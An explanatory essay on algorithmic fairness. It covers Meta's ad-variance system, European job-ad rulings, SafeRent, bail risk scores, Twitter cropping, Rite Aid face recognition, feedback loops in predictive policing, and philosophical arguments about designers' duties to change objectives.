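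The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so their benchmark was the average audience of the ads that ran with the system on, which was 42% Black and 45% male. This makes the system look somewhat better, since any set of ads will lie fairly close to its own average. The test also would not have shown whether the system was steering every ad towards the wrong mix. Even so, ads as different as those for golf and for the hair product reached audiences with similar racial mixes, which is what the system is meant to achieve.

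With the improvement, reach, the number of different people who see an ad, fell by an average of 9.82%, and the cost per person reached rose by 12.02%. The drop in reach explains most of the rise in cost, since reaching 9.82% fewer people for the same $20 costs about 11% more per person. The two ads in a pair had to run on different audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other, and rival bids may have differed between those audiences. Repeating each test three times reduces that problem. A $20 campaign is also a poor guide to how the system affects the cost of a very large one.

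Imana and colleagues looked for levelling down in the six pairs that used the hair-product ad, which they expected to favour Black women. In four pairs, the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups. In a fifth, one group lost a lot of exposure without a corresponding gain for the other. The sample is small and involves a single ad, but it shows that levelling down can happen on the real platform, as it did in the hypothetical auction with lower bids for men. Joachim Baumann and colleagues had predicted this from simulations and found that a rule against reducing an ad's total impressions would prevent it.

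The hair-product ad also shows that the system corrects a skew in either direction. The system reduced the number of Black users and women who saw the ad because the variance formula uses absolute differences, which count a surplus of Black viewers the same as a shortage. It would do the same to a job ad that reached more Black women than the benchmark.

Another weakness, which both Ebadolahi and Imana's team criticise, is counting impressions instead of people. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero, although 99% of the people who saw it are men. Counting people would give a variance of 49%.

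### Job and credit ads

In October 2023 Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads in the United States, and said it would launch it for housing and job ads in Canada by the end of the month. Austin called the extension another step towards fairness in Meta's advertising. He wrote that the industry's approach to algorithmic fairness was still evolving, but that Meta could not wait for a consensus.

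The extended version seems much weaker. Imana and colleagues reran the hair-product ad on three audiences, this time labelling it as a job or credit ad.

| Label on the ad | Share of showings to Black users |
|---|---|
| No label, system off | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The ads labelled as job or credit ads had a variance of roughly 13% to 18% when measured against the estimated benchmark of 42%, above the 10% limit for most housing ads. The settlement sets no targets for these categories, and Meta has published none, so Meta did not break the agreement. But employers could not count on the system to work equally well for every kind of ad.

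### Splitting the budget

More simply, a platform could give each group its own share of the budget. Imana and colleagues divided $20 equally among four campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system. They ran 36 such comparisons with the same six ads. In the great majority, the split campaigns reached more Black users, more white users, more men and more women, at a lower cost per person.

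This result suggests that fairer delivery need not cost the advertiser as much as it does under Meta's system. The study doesn't establish why splitting works better. One possible reason is that each campaign can still be delivered to the people in its group who are cheapest to reach, while Meta's system has to correct a single campaign after the skew has appeared. In the tests, Meta's system took a few hours to have any effect, which is a substantial part of a 24-hour campaign.

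Spending equally on ads to men and women can still produce unequal audiences. If it costs $10 to show an ad to 1,000 men and $14 to show it to 1,000 women, a budget of $10 for each sex buys 1,000 showings to men and about 714 to women. Men then receive about 58% of the showings, as one would expect from Lambrecht and Tucker's finding. Meta could even out the showings by spending a larger share of the budget on women, but it would have to give up equal spending.

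Splitting also gets harder as the number of groups grows. Two sexes and four racial groups make eight campaigns, and adding three age bands makes 24, each with a small budget. Most advertisers don't know the race of their audience and can't target housing or job ads by sex, so Meta would have to split the budget for them. Meta already estimates race for its current system and has tools that automatically divide an advertiser's budget between campaigns. Imana and colleagues present budget-splitting as an example of a better trade-off, not a finished solution.

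They also suggest changing the objective more directly, by letting users turn off relevance optimisation for housing, job and credit ads. Meta would then stop ranking these ads by its prediction of who will click. In the electrician example, this would remove the advantage men got from their higher estimated action rate, but it would not lower the price of women's attention.

### After the court's oversight

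The court was due to oversee Meta's compliance until 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have said publicly whether the system has continued since then. The Justice Department's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by the reviewer, Guidehouse. In the latest, from October 2024, Guidehouse again found that Meta had met its targets, this time for May to August 2024.

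Meta kept some of its other restrictions after the oversight ended. On 9 July 2026 ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, recorded that Meta still required advertisers to declare housing, job and financial ads and to use restricted targeting options for them. Those rules limit what advertisers can choose, but they don't show how Meta's auction treats the ads. If Meta has kept the Variance Reduction System without binding targets, the results for job and credit ads suggest that the system may now do less for housing ads too.

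### European rulings on job ads

In Europe, complaints have focused on job ads. Global Witness, a campaign group based in Britain, bought Facebook ads for real vacancies, using neutral wording and pictures. Facebook showed ads for electricians and mechanics mainly to men, and ads for teachers and hairdressers mainly to women, according to *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 Anadolu Ajansı interview with Berty Bannor of the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann. Tests in the Netherlands and France had similar results.

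The two organisations took the Dutch results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated on the basis of sex. Their law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, explains that the Institute treated showing job ads as a service under Dutch equal-treatment law. The Global Witness research was enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. The complainants therefore did not have to work out how the algorithm produced the skew, which would have been very difficult without access to Meta's estimates and bids.

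The Institute also held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and take measures to neutralise it. Meta would have to look at each kind of job separately, as the American system does for each ad. Otherwise, Facebook could reach equal numbers of men and women across all job ads by showing ads for electrician jobs to men and ads for hairdresser jobs to women.

Meta argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Anadolu Ajansı also reports that, according to Bannor, Meta acknowledged at the hearing that its algorithm uses gender, age, location and interests to decide who sees which ad. The complainants had also found differences between age groups, but the Institute did not find age discrimination.

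France's Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, also ruled on 10 October 2025 that Meta's system treats Facebook users differently by gender when it delivers job ads, and that this is indirect discrimination. It recommended that Meta make their delivery non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to respond. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported in November that Meta disputed the decision.

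## Restricting or ending a system's use

Meta kept its ad delivery algorithm and adjusted the bids, but it stopped offering its Special Ad Audience tool for housing ads. The second step changed how a model was used without changing the model itself. Organisations can make this kind of change by excluding some people or decisions from a system, using its predictions to offer help instead of a penalty, returning the decision to the person it affects, or switching the system off.

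### Excluding tenants with housing vouchers

SafeRent Solutions screens rental applicants for American landlords. Its reports included a score that landlords could rely on but not adjust. Two tenants, Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, led a class action over the score's effect on people who use public housing vouchers. According to Cohen Milstein, one of the law firms that represented them, housing authorities pay an average of more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord, but the score did not account for this.

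On a rent of $2,000, the authorities would pay $1,460 and the tenant $540. Someone with a history of unpaid bills might struggle to pay $2,000 a month but reliably pay $540, yet the score would be the same in both cases.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024) covers voucher holders who were refused homes in Massachusetts because of their SafeRent scores. Besides paying $2.275 million, SafeRent agreed to stop giving landlords a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation for voucher holders. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports that these terms last five years, so they still apply in 2026. A landlord who asks for a score must certify that the applicant does not currently have a voucher. According to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final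 settlement*, an outside party acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate any new score before SafeRent introduces it.

The company said it settled because defending the score "would divert time and resources" from its main business, according to a statement quoted in *Mass rental applicants using housing vouchers settle discrimination lawsuit* (2024).

SafeRent could have tried a different remedy, such as predicting how much rent a landlord would lose after counting the voucher payment. That would have required payment records for voucher holders, whereas no longer scoring them required no new data and took effect at once. But landlords can still get the rest of the report, and may turn down an applicant with a poor credit history even without a score.

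### Offering help instead of detention

American courts use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial. In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) argue that the debate over bias in these scores neglects what the scores are for. A score built from fixed facts, such as age and criminal record, can give a judge a reason not to release someone, but little idea of what would make release safer. Barabas and colleagues want courts to use data to find out what causes people to reoffend or miss court, and which kinds of help work.

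Prediction alone can't show which interventions work. Barabas and colleagues give the example of heavy policing, which produces both more arrests and more resentment of the police. Resentment will then predict arrest, but therapy that reduced resentment would not reduce arrests, because the police would still be there. To learn what works, a court has to run an experiment or compare otherwise similar people who did and did not receive help. A randomised trial in Philadelphia found that light community supervision reduced new offences among low-risk offenders more than intensive supervision did.

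Their paper proposes such a system, but they had not built one. The closest existing practice is sending court reminders. In *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) found that clearer summons forms and text messages reduced missed court dates in New York City by 13% to 21%.

Suppose 150 of 1,000 defendants would miss court, and a model flags 100 people, 50 of whom would miss it. Jailing all 100 would prevent 50 missed dates but lock up 50 people who would have come. If text message reminders cut missed dates by 20%, the court could prevent 30 by sending them to all 1,000 defendants, without using a model or jailing anyone. However, the New York study concerned low-level offences, so reminders may be less effective for people facing long sentences, who have more reason to flee.

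A court or school that can help only some people still has to choose them, and the people at highest risk are not always the right choice. Suppose tutoring lowers the chance of dropping out from 60% to 55% for one group of 100 students, and from 30% to 15% for another group of 100. With 100 places, a school that selects by risk prevents 5 dropouts, while one that selects by benefit prevents 15. Past records of students who had no tutoring could make the 60% and 30% estimates more precise, but they can't show how much tutoring helps.

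### Returning the choice to users

Twitter began using an algorithm to crop photographs in 2018. The algorithm used a model trained on eye-tracking data to predict where people look in a picture, and centred each crop on the point with the highest score. In September 2020, users posted examples in which it showed a white person and cut out a Black one.

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, tested this on photographs of celebrities. For each pair of groups, they joined two pictures side by side, recorded which person the algorithm chose, and repeated this 10,000 times. An algorithm that treated the groups equally would choose each one half the time. The table converts the gaps reported in Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) into shares of the times chosen.

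| Comparison | Group chosen more often | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |

Users had also complained that the algorithm focused on women's bodies. In samples of 100 pictures of each sex, the researchers found that about three crops in 100 missed the head and focused instead on things like the number on a sports shirt.

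Always cropping around the highest-scoring point can exaggerate a small difference, much as PULSE exaggerated the majority of dogs in its training data. Yee and colleagues considered choosing the point at random, with higher-scoring points proportionally more likely. But the same photograph would be cropped differently from one post to the next, and some crops would land on an unimportant part of the picture.

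The researchers instead recommended abandoning automatic cropping where possible. They argued that equal rates would not resolve the problem, because a crop's meaning depends on its context. For example, singling out the darker-skinned of two people has a different effect if the caption is about criminals than if it is about software engineers. The algorithm also gave users no say in how their posted pictures looked. Twitter agreed that cropping "is a decision best made by people". By May 2021 its apps showed photographs of standard proportions in full and let users preview them before posting.

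X, as Twitter is now called, still has the 2021 announcement on its blog, though that doesn't establish how it handles pictures in 2026.

Returning the choice to users was easy here because they lose little by making it themselves. They may cut out the same people the algorithm did, but a single rule no longer applies to everyone. A welfare office could not let applicants decide their own claims, and a landlord would not let tenants approve their own applications.

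### Switching a system off

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for people it suspected of shoplifting and other offences. Employees added photographs to a watchlist of tens of thousands of people, and the system alerted staff when a customer seemed to match one. Staff often had instructions to ask the person to leave and call the police if the person refused.

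The FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, alleged in a 2023 complaint that Rite Aid's facial recognition system had produced thousands of false matches. A single photograph triggered more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. The FTC said Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy, had used blurred pictures despite a supplier's warning, and had not properly tracked the system's errors. It also said false matches were more likely in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group than in areas where white people were.

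Better photographs would have prevented some of these mistakes but would not have changed where Rite Aid installed the cameras. According to the FTC's complaint, as quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, about 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in other areas. By these figures, a store in those other areas was about six times as likely to have the system, so customers there would have been scanned far more often even with perfect matching.

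To settle the case, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for security. The proposed order also required it to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them. Rite Aid would need evidence that any later system identifying people by their bodies or faces was accurate, and would have to shut the system down if it could not control the risks. The ban no longer has any practical effect on the stores, because Rite Aid closed the last 89 of them in October 2025 (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*).

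Other withdrawals lead to a replacement. The British Home Office used a "streaming tool" to grade visa applications red, amber or green. Relocate Magazine's *UK abandons racist visa algorithm* (2020) reports that the department's lawyers admitted it kept a secret list of suspect nationalities, during a lawsuit by the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a technology campaign group. Applicants from those countries were automatically more likely to get a red grade.

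The Home Office suspended its visa algorithm from 7 August 2020, "pending a redesign of the process", as the claimants' barristers reported in Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). It did not accept the claims against it, according to PoliticsHome's *Home Office to end use of racist algorithm for UK visa decisions*. In the meantime, it sorted applications by personal attributes such as past travel. This may have brought back some of the old pattern, since people from countries whose citizens rarely get visas have had less chance to travel.

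The system that replaced the nationality-based tool still automatically sorts applications into different routes. The independent inspector of borders and immigration (ICIBI) examined it two years later in *An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023*. According to EIN, an immigration-law website, the inspector found that it was mostly working well. EIN (2025) was still asking how much the 2020 victory had changed.

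### How decisions create their own evidence

The claimants had also objected that the visa tool produced a feedback loop. Suppose applicants from two countries are equally entitled to a visa, but one country is on the suspect list. Officials look harder for reasons to refuse its applicants, and turn down 20% of them compared with 10% of those from the other country. At the next review, the higher refusal rate seems to justify keeping that country on the list.

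Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to decide where to send patrols. Patrols find crime only where they go, and the police add what they find to the records, which creates a feedback loop. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) worked out what this loop does over time.

In a simplified version of the model, a city makes 1,000 patrols a month across two districts. A patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in district A and an 11% chance in district B. The city starts with 500 patrols in each district, then divides each month's patrols in proportion to the crimes patrols recorded in each district the month before.

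| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 12 | 260 | 740 | 26 | 81 |
| 24 | 100 | 900 | 10 | 99 |
| 48 | 11 | 989 | 1 | 109 |

The second month's division is right if the aim is to match patrols to crime. But B's 58 recorded crimes then reflect its slightly higher crime rate and its extra patrols, and the software treats the additional crimes those patrols record as evidence of more crime. The ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by 10% every month. Ensign and colleagues proved that in their model, where records accumulate over time, nearly all patrols eventually go to the district with more crime, however small the difference.

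If both districts had the same crime rate, the monthly version would preserve the initial imbalance in patrols. A city that began with 700 patrols in A and 300 in B would record 70 crimes in A and 30 in B, and would keep sending 70% of its patrols to A. In the researchers' model, the final division depends on the initial records and on chance. Neither version would reveal that the districts had equal crime rates.

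The team also ran simulations with estimates of drug use in two districts of Oakland, California. The first district would have received 56.7% of patrols if they had matched the estimates, but the model eventually sent all of them there. Crimes reported by residents weaken the feedback loop, because people can call the police from a district without patrols. When reports and patrol findings have equal weight, the researchers' formula gives the first district about 60% of patrols, which is still above 56.7%.

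More records of the same kind make the error worse, but Ensign and colleagues found that the city can correct it by discarding some of them. For each district, the city discards a share of the crimes found by patrols equal to the district's share of patrols. In month 24, it would discard 90% of B's 99 crimes and 10% of A's 10, leaving about 9.9 in B and 9 in A. This matches the true ratio of 11 to 10, so the next month's patrols would return to 524 in B and 476 in A.

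This data remedy leaves the prediction software unchanged. It depends on knowing how patrols were distributed and on officers finding crimes at the rate they occur. If officers in B record minor offences that officers in A ignore, the filter will preserve the difference. It also can't help with a district that gets no patrols, since the filter would have no records to keep. It doesn't settle whether a district with 10% more crime should have 10% more police, which is a question about the objective.

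### The case against predictive optimisation

Some researchers think whole classes of system need special justification before use. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) use "predictive optimisation" for systems that apply machine learning to predict an individual's future and then make decisions about that person. Bail scores are one example. The term excludes software that sends patrols to districts, because its decisions are about places, and programs that copy the judgements of past admissions officers.

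The researchers searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and chose eight important ones to study. They argue that seven flaws recur and that redesigning a system will not easily remove them.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, can give a high score because of poverty or abuse, which call for different responses |
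| The target differs from what matters | COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, predicts arrests, not crimes |
| The training data differ from the people scored | Upstart, a lender, has repayment records only for people who got loans |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A model with two inputs was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which had access to 137 |
| Error rates differ between groups | COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants more often |
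| People cannot effectively contest decisions | A fault distorted some of the Allegheny scores, and the families had no way of knowing |
| People adapt to the system | COMPAS asks defendants whether a hungry person has a right to steal, and they can guess the safe answer |

Each of these flaws might be tolerable alone, but Wang and colleagues argue that together they undermine the claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency on which developers sell such systems. They conclude that predictive optimisation is "presumptively illegitimate", so developers should have to show that a system avoids these flaws before anyone uses it, rather than critics having to prove harm each time. This burden should be heaviest where the stakes are high and people have no alternative, as with detention before trial, and much lighter for a travel agency predicting who wants a holiday.

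They looked for seven flaws in eight systems and found concrete evidence in 22 of the 56 cases. For the other 34, they relied on partial evidence, such as studies of similar systems or their own analysis. They attribute many of these gaps to companies' secrecy, which is a reason to put the burden on developers. But the gaps make the claim that the flaws are universal less secure than the claim about COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, which account for 12 of the 22 cases with concrete evidence.

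The view that redesign can't easily help is also too strong for some of the flaws. One of the eight systems predicts medical risk, and Obermeyer and colleagues greatly reduced the racial gap in such a system by changing the outcome it was trained to predict. Ensign and colleagues' filter corrects one sort of unrepresentative data. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that developers can address individual flaws but think each repair gives up some of the low cost and simplicity that made the system attractive.

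They suggest several replacements. A college could hold a lottery among all applicants who meet a minimum standard, without claiming to know which of them will do best. Or an organisation could use simple categories, as American states did when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce. The states gave priority to groups such as health workers and the old, rather than using a model to rank everyone by risk of death. This let people see when their turn would come and argue about the order. Categories have their own bias, since well-organised groups can lobby to be included.

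Wang and colleagues also allow that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harm. They word their thesis differently in the 2024 journal version, writing that the flaws cause predictive optimisation "to fail on its own terms". All four later co-wrote *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) with 31 other researchers. That paper is about connecting predictions to decisions about what to do.

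### Algorithms and judges in bail decisions

When an organisation withdraws an algorithm, people usually make the decisions instead. The best-known evidence that people can do worse than an algorithm comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which studied 758,027 bail decisions made in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the researchers trained a model to predict that.

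The researchers estimated that following the model could have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without more missed dates. Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest. Of those released, 56.3% missed court and 62.7% were arrested again. When the researchers set the model's release rate to be the same for every racial group, the estimated reduction in missed dates was still about 23%.

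Selective labels make these estimates uncertain, as they did in the hiring study. The main calculation assumes that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. This makes the model look better than it is if judges jailed some defendants because they noticed something worrying in the courtroom that the records don't show.

Cases reach judges more or less by chance, so the researchers therefore also compared strict and lenient judges, much as Li and colleagues compared recruiters. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 14 of the 90 miss court. Strict judges release 80, and 12 miss court. The model picks the 10 riskiest of the 90 people the lenient judges released, whose outcomes are known. If 5 of those 10 missed court, jailing them would have left 80 people released and 9 missed dates, compared with the strict judges' 12. In the real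 data too, the model chose whom to jail better than the strict judges did.

Barabas and colleagues reject the assumption that a bail decision is mainly a forecast. Judges also choose the conditions of release, which affect what defendants do later. The paper cites research by Gupta and colleagues finding that high bail, which often leads to detention, increases reoffending in the long run. A comparison of missed court dates leaves out this harm, along with the lost jobs and separated families that a judge might reasonably consider in a close case.

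Wang and colleagues make a similar objection to an earlier paper by Kleinberg and others, which called for more use of prediction in public policy. That paper's main example was hip and knee replacement, which is of little use to a patient who dies within a year. By its figures, reallocating operations from the 10% of patients at highest risk of dying would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year, nearly four for each futile operation avoided. The paper's defenders could answer that other eligible patients would get those operations, so the number of people treated would not fall. Whether that is fair depends on how much each patient would gain, which the model did not predict.

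New York's results also do not apply to every algorithm. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which people with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. They also cite a finding by Cheng and colleagues that the Allegheny tool's recommendations were more racially unequal than those made before it. By contrast, Li and colleagues' hiring models had a much better estimated yield than recruiters. In Amsterdam, both the caseworkers and Smart Check made biased errors. Whether withdrawing a system makes decisions fairer therefore has to be measured for that system and the people who would replace it.

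The New York figures also depend on judges following the model's recommendations. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) studied more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, which began requiring judges to consider a risk score in 2011. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose. The score had no effect on racial disparities in detention once Stevenson accounted for regional trends. Withdrawing a score that judges largely ignore would change little. To achieve the gains estimated for New York, a court would have to change how judges use the score as well as improve its predictions.

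## Whether designers owe people a different objective

An organisation that could redesign an unequal system may deny that it has any duty to do so. Its model may be accurate, its aim may be legitimate, and other people may have caused the inequality in its results. Philosophers disagree about how far these facts excuse it.

### Accuracy as a neutral aim

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Gabbrielle Johnson argues that values shape inference itself, the step from data to a conclusion. A designer might disagree and say that maximising accuracy is a purely technical task, with values coming in only through the data and the uses people make of the predictions. Johnson's claim is more ambitious than the claim that values influence which problems people use machine learning to solve, which Johnson takes as agreed. That agreed claim would cover much of the choice of a target, such as predicting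 patients' costs instead of their health needs.

Johnson's first premise is that data alone never determine a single conclusion, so designers have to add assumptions, such as a preference for simple models. The second is that social circumstances affect which assumptions seem reasonable and whom they harm. For example, in 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the sleeping pill Ambien with the same recommended dose for men and women. Twenty years later, research on impaired driving showed that doctors had been prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should take. Assuming that one dose suited everyone was simpler, but it seemed adequate only because researchers treated men's bodies as the standard.

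Johnson also argues from the risk of error. Suppose software detects people, and missing a person is *c* times as costly as a false alarm. If there is a probability *p* that a shape is a person, ignoring it costs *p* × *c* on average and reacting costs 1 − *p*. Reacting is therefore better when

*p* > 1/(1 + *c*)

If the software switches on office lights, a miss and a false alarm might be equally bad, and it should react when the estimated probability is above 50%. If it controls a car's brakes and a miss is 999 times worse than a false alarm, it should react above 0.1%. Designers can't learn from training data how much worse one error is than the other.

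The designer could report only the probability and let the user choose the threshold. Johnson grants for the sake of argument that calculating a probability might be free of values, but points out that most systems in use also classify people. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), does not find Johnson's argument fully successful, because designers also have good reasons for their choices that concern only finding the truth. But Sterkenburg agrees that value judgements become inevitable once designers put those reasons into practice.

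If so, a designer can't avoid responsibility for an objective by calling it the accurate one. That doesn't establish which objective the designer should choose. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* addresses the resulting problem of distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate influences of values.

### Compounding past injustice

Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, gives a reason to change even an accurate system. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

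1. A decision-maker compounds an injustice by taking a past wrong, or its immediate effects, as a reason for acting, and thereby making the harm worse.
2. The fact that an action would compound an injustice is a moral reason against it.
3. Accurate predictions often depend on traits that past wrongs produced, such as low pay, poor health or weak skills.
4. Decision-makers therefore have a reason not to act on such predictions, though other reasons can outweigh it.

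Hellman's clearest example is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse who wants life insurance. Abuse victims are more likely to die in the coming year, so an insurer that prices risk accurately will charge Amy more. The abuse then harms her financially as well as physically.

Suppose an insurer sells $100,000 life insurance policies to 1,000 people. Of these, 980 have a 0.1% chance of dying that year, and 20 abuse victims have a 0.5% chance. Accurate prices, ignoring the insurer's costs, are $100 and $500. A single price of $108 would cover all the expected claims, with each victim paying $392 less and everyone else paying $8 more. But if a competitor charged the other 980 customers $100, they might all leave. The first insurer would then lose an average of $7,840 a year on the 20 who remained. Hellman concludes that insurers should not charge victims more, and that it may take a law to make this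 possible.

The argument matters most where fixing the data does not remedy the injustice. Hellman distinguishes injustice that makes data inaccurate, such as sexist managers' ratings of women, from injustice that accurate data reflect, such as lower wages caused by employers' discrimination. In the published version, *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2023), Hellman stresses that improving accuracy will not reduce the second kind of unfairness.

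Changing the inputs may not help either. In another of Hellman's examples, Darnell earns less because employers discriminated against him. A lender stops using income and instead predicts repayment from credit history, health and marital status. Discrimination may have affected all three, so the lender may still compound the injustice.

A different target can sometimes help. Hellman describes Aliyah, who lacks skills because the state underfunded her school. An employer's model that predicts applicants' performance in their first month might rank her below a better-educated rival. If six months of training would close the gap, a model that predicts performance after training would no longer rank her lower because of her schooling. But if the gap persisted, the employer would have to decide how much output to give up by hiring her. Hellman accepts that the principle may change the decision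 only for candidates slightly behind their competitors.

Decision-makers seldom know for certain that injustice caused a correlation. Hellman thinks good evidence is enough, and that the reason to avoid acting on a correlation grows stronger with the evidence. The idea predates machine learning. Hellman (2017), in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, finds it in a 1969 case in which a US appeals court prohibited a seniority system that kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs.

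### Firms that did not cause the injustice

A lender could answer that it didn't discriminate against Darnell and is only trying to avoid bad loans, and that if society owes him compensation, everyone should pay for it through taxes, not just the firms he approaches. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson, whom Hedden quotes in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, gives this answer some support. He thinks bans on disparate impact are best understood as "redistributive programs to expand access to opportunity". If that is right, a firm whose accurate model disadvantages a group hasn't necessarily wronged anyone, although a legislature may still have good reasons to restrict the model.

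Hellman's principle limits how people may treat victims now, and Hellman distinguishes that limit from the duty to compensate them. The lender didn't cause Darnell's low income, but it chooses how to respond to it.

Much then depends on whether refusing Darnell a loan makes the harm worse or merely fails to relieve it. The lender could say that he had no loan before he applied and has none now, so it has taken nothing from him. Hellman would reply that wage discrimination has now deprived him of a house as well as income. To accept either description, I would first have to decide what lenders owe applicants, which is the question in dispute.

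### Treating like cases alike

In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2022) argue that an accurate lending model can be unjust as a procedure, regardless of who caused the underlying inequality. Just procedures treat like cases alike and different cases differently. In their example, a single mother has gaps in her employment because she couldn't find affordable childcare. A couple lives in a district where lenders once refused loans on racial grounds and schools are still underfunded. Another applicant has had none of these disadvantages but presents the same credit risk. A lender that looks only at risk treats them all alike, although injustice explains the risk for the mother and the couple but not for the other applicant.

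Deleting race and sex from the model would not solve this problem. Districts where lenders once refused loans tend to have more pavement and fewer trees, so even a neighbourhood's average temperature can reveal its racial history. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach add that removing these inputs makes it harder for staff to see how much injustice has affected the results.

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think people in an unjust society may rely on a system's predictions, but only with caution. They argue that staff must consider how injustice has affected the cases before deciding which ones are alike. When the evidence is highly uncertain, staff must suspend judgement and gather more. They call forming a belief too early on such evidence "doxastic negligence". They also say that in some settings it may be better to change laws or institutions, or to reconsider whether to use an algorithm at all.

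These conditions rule out automatic refusals based on a risk score, but leave much of the lending decision open. The single mother may have a stronger claim than the fourth applicant, yet a loan she can't repay could leave her worse off. The lender still has to decide whether her claim justifies a lower threshold, a smaller loan or neither.

### The limits of an ideal pattern

One way to settle such questions is to describe a just society, measure how far a model's results depart from those that society would produce, and change the model to narrow the gap. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, argue that much technical work on fairness follows this approach, which political philosophers call ideal theory. Those who use non-ideal theory start from an actual complaint, ask what caused the problem, and then ask who should fix it.

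Decisions can match a required pattern across groups and still be unjust. Fazelpour and Lipton imagine a judge who denies parole to every defendant without considering the facts. All groups get the same result, but the judge has wronged people who were entitled to a proper hearing.

The same pattern can also have different causes. Asian students are overrepresented in American higher education compared with white students, and white students compared with Black students. Both gaps violate demographic parity, but the first arose despite discrimination against Asian students, and the second from discrimination against Black students. A formula that treats all groups symmetrically can't distinguish between these cases.

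A third danger is that the correction will harm people it should help. Lipton and other colleagues studied methods that equalise selection rates without using sex when making decisions. On real data from a graduate programme in computer science, such a method favoured applicants in subfields popular with women, rather than women as such.

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to a department. 700 of the women and 300 of the men apply in human-computer interaction, and the rest apply in machine learning. If the department admits 20% of each group in human-computer interaction and 30% of each group in machine learning, it admits 230 women and 270 men. If it admits 25% in both fields, it admits 250 of each, but the number of women admitted in machine learning, where they are scarcer, falls from 90 to 75.

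Fazelpour and Lipton also reinterpret the theorem that an imperfect model can't equalise every error measure when base rates differ. A decision-maker controls only its own predictions, not the history behind the base rates, so the theorem shows that no single organisation can remove every disparity by itself, not that fairness is impossible.

Fazelpour and Lipton's approach is more demanding for designers than applying a formula, because it requires evidence about causes and long-term effects. They acknowledge that nobody can apply it without an account of when a particular decision-maker may or must intervene, but they don't supply one.

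### Hedden's coins

Fazelpour and Lipton still regard disparities as useful warnings. Hedden uses an invented case to argue that a disparity is almost never enough to make a predictor unfair.

Everyone in a population receives a coin at random and then goes at random to room A or room B. Each coin is labelled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses the label as the score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates, the results are as follows.

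| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Correct predictions of heads | 9 | 6 |
| Wrong predictions of heads | 3 | 4 |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 40% |
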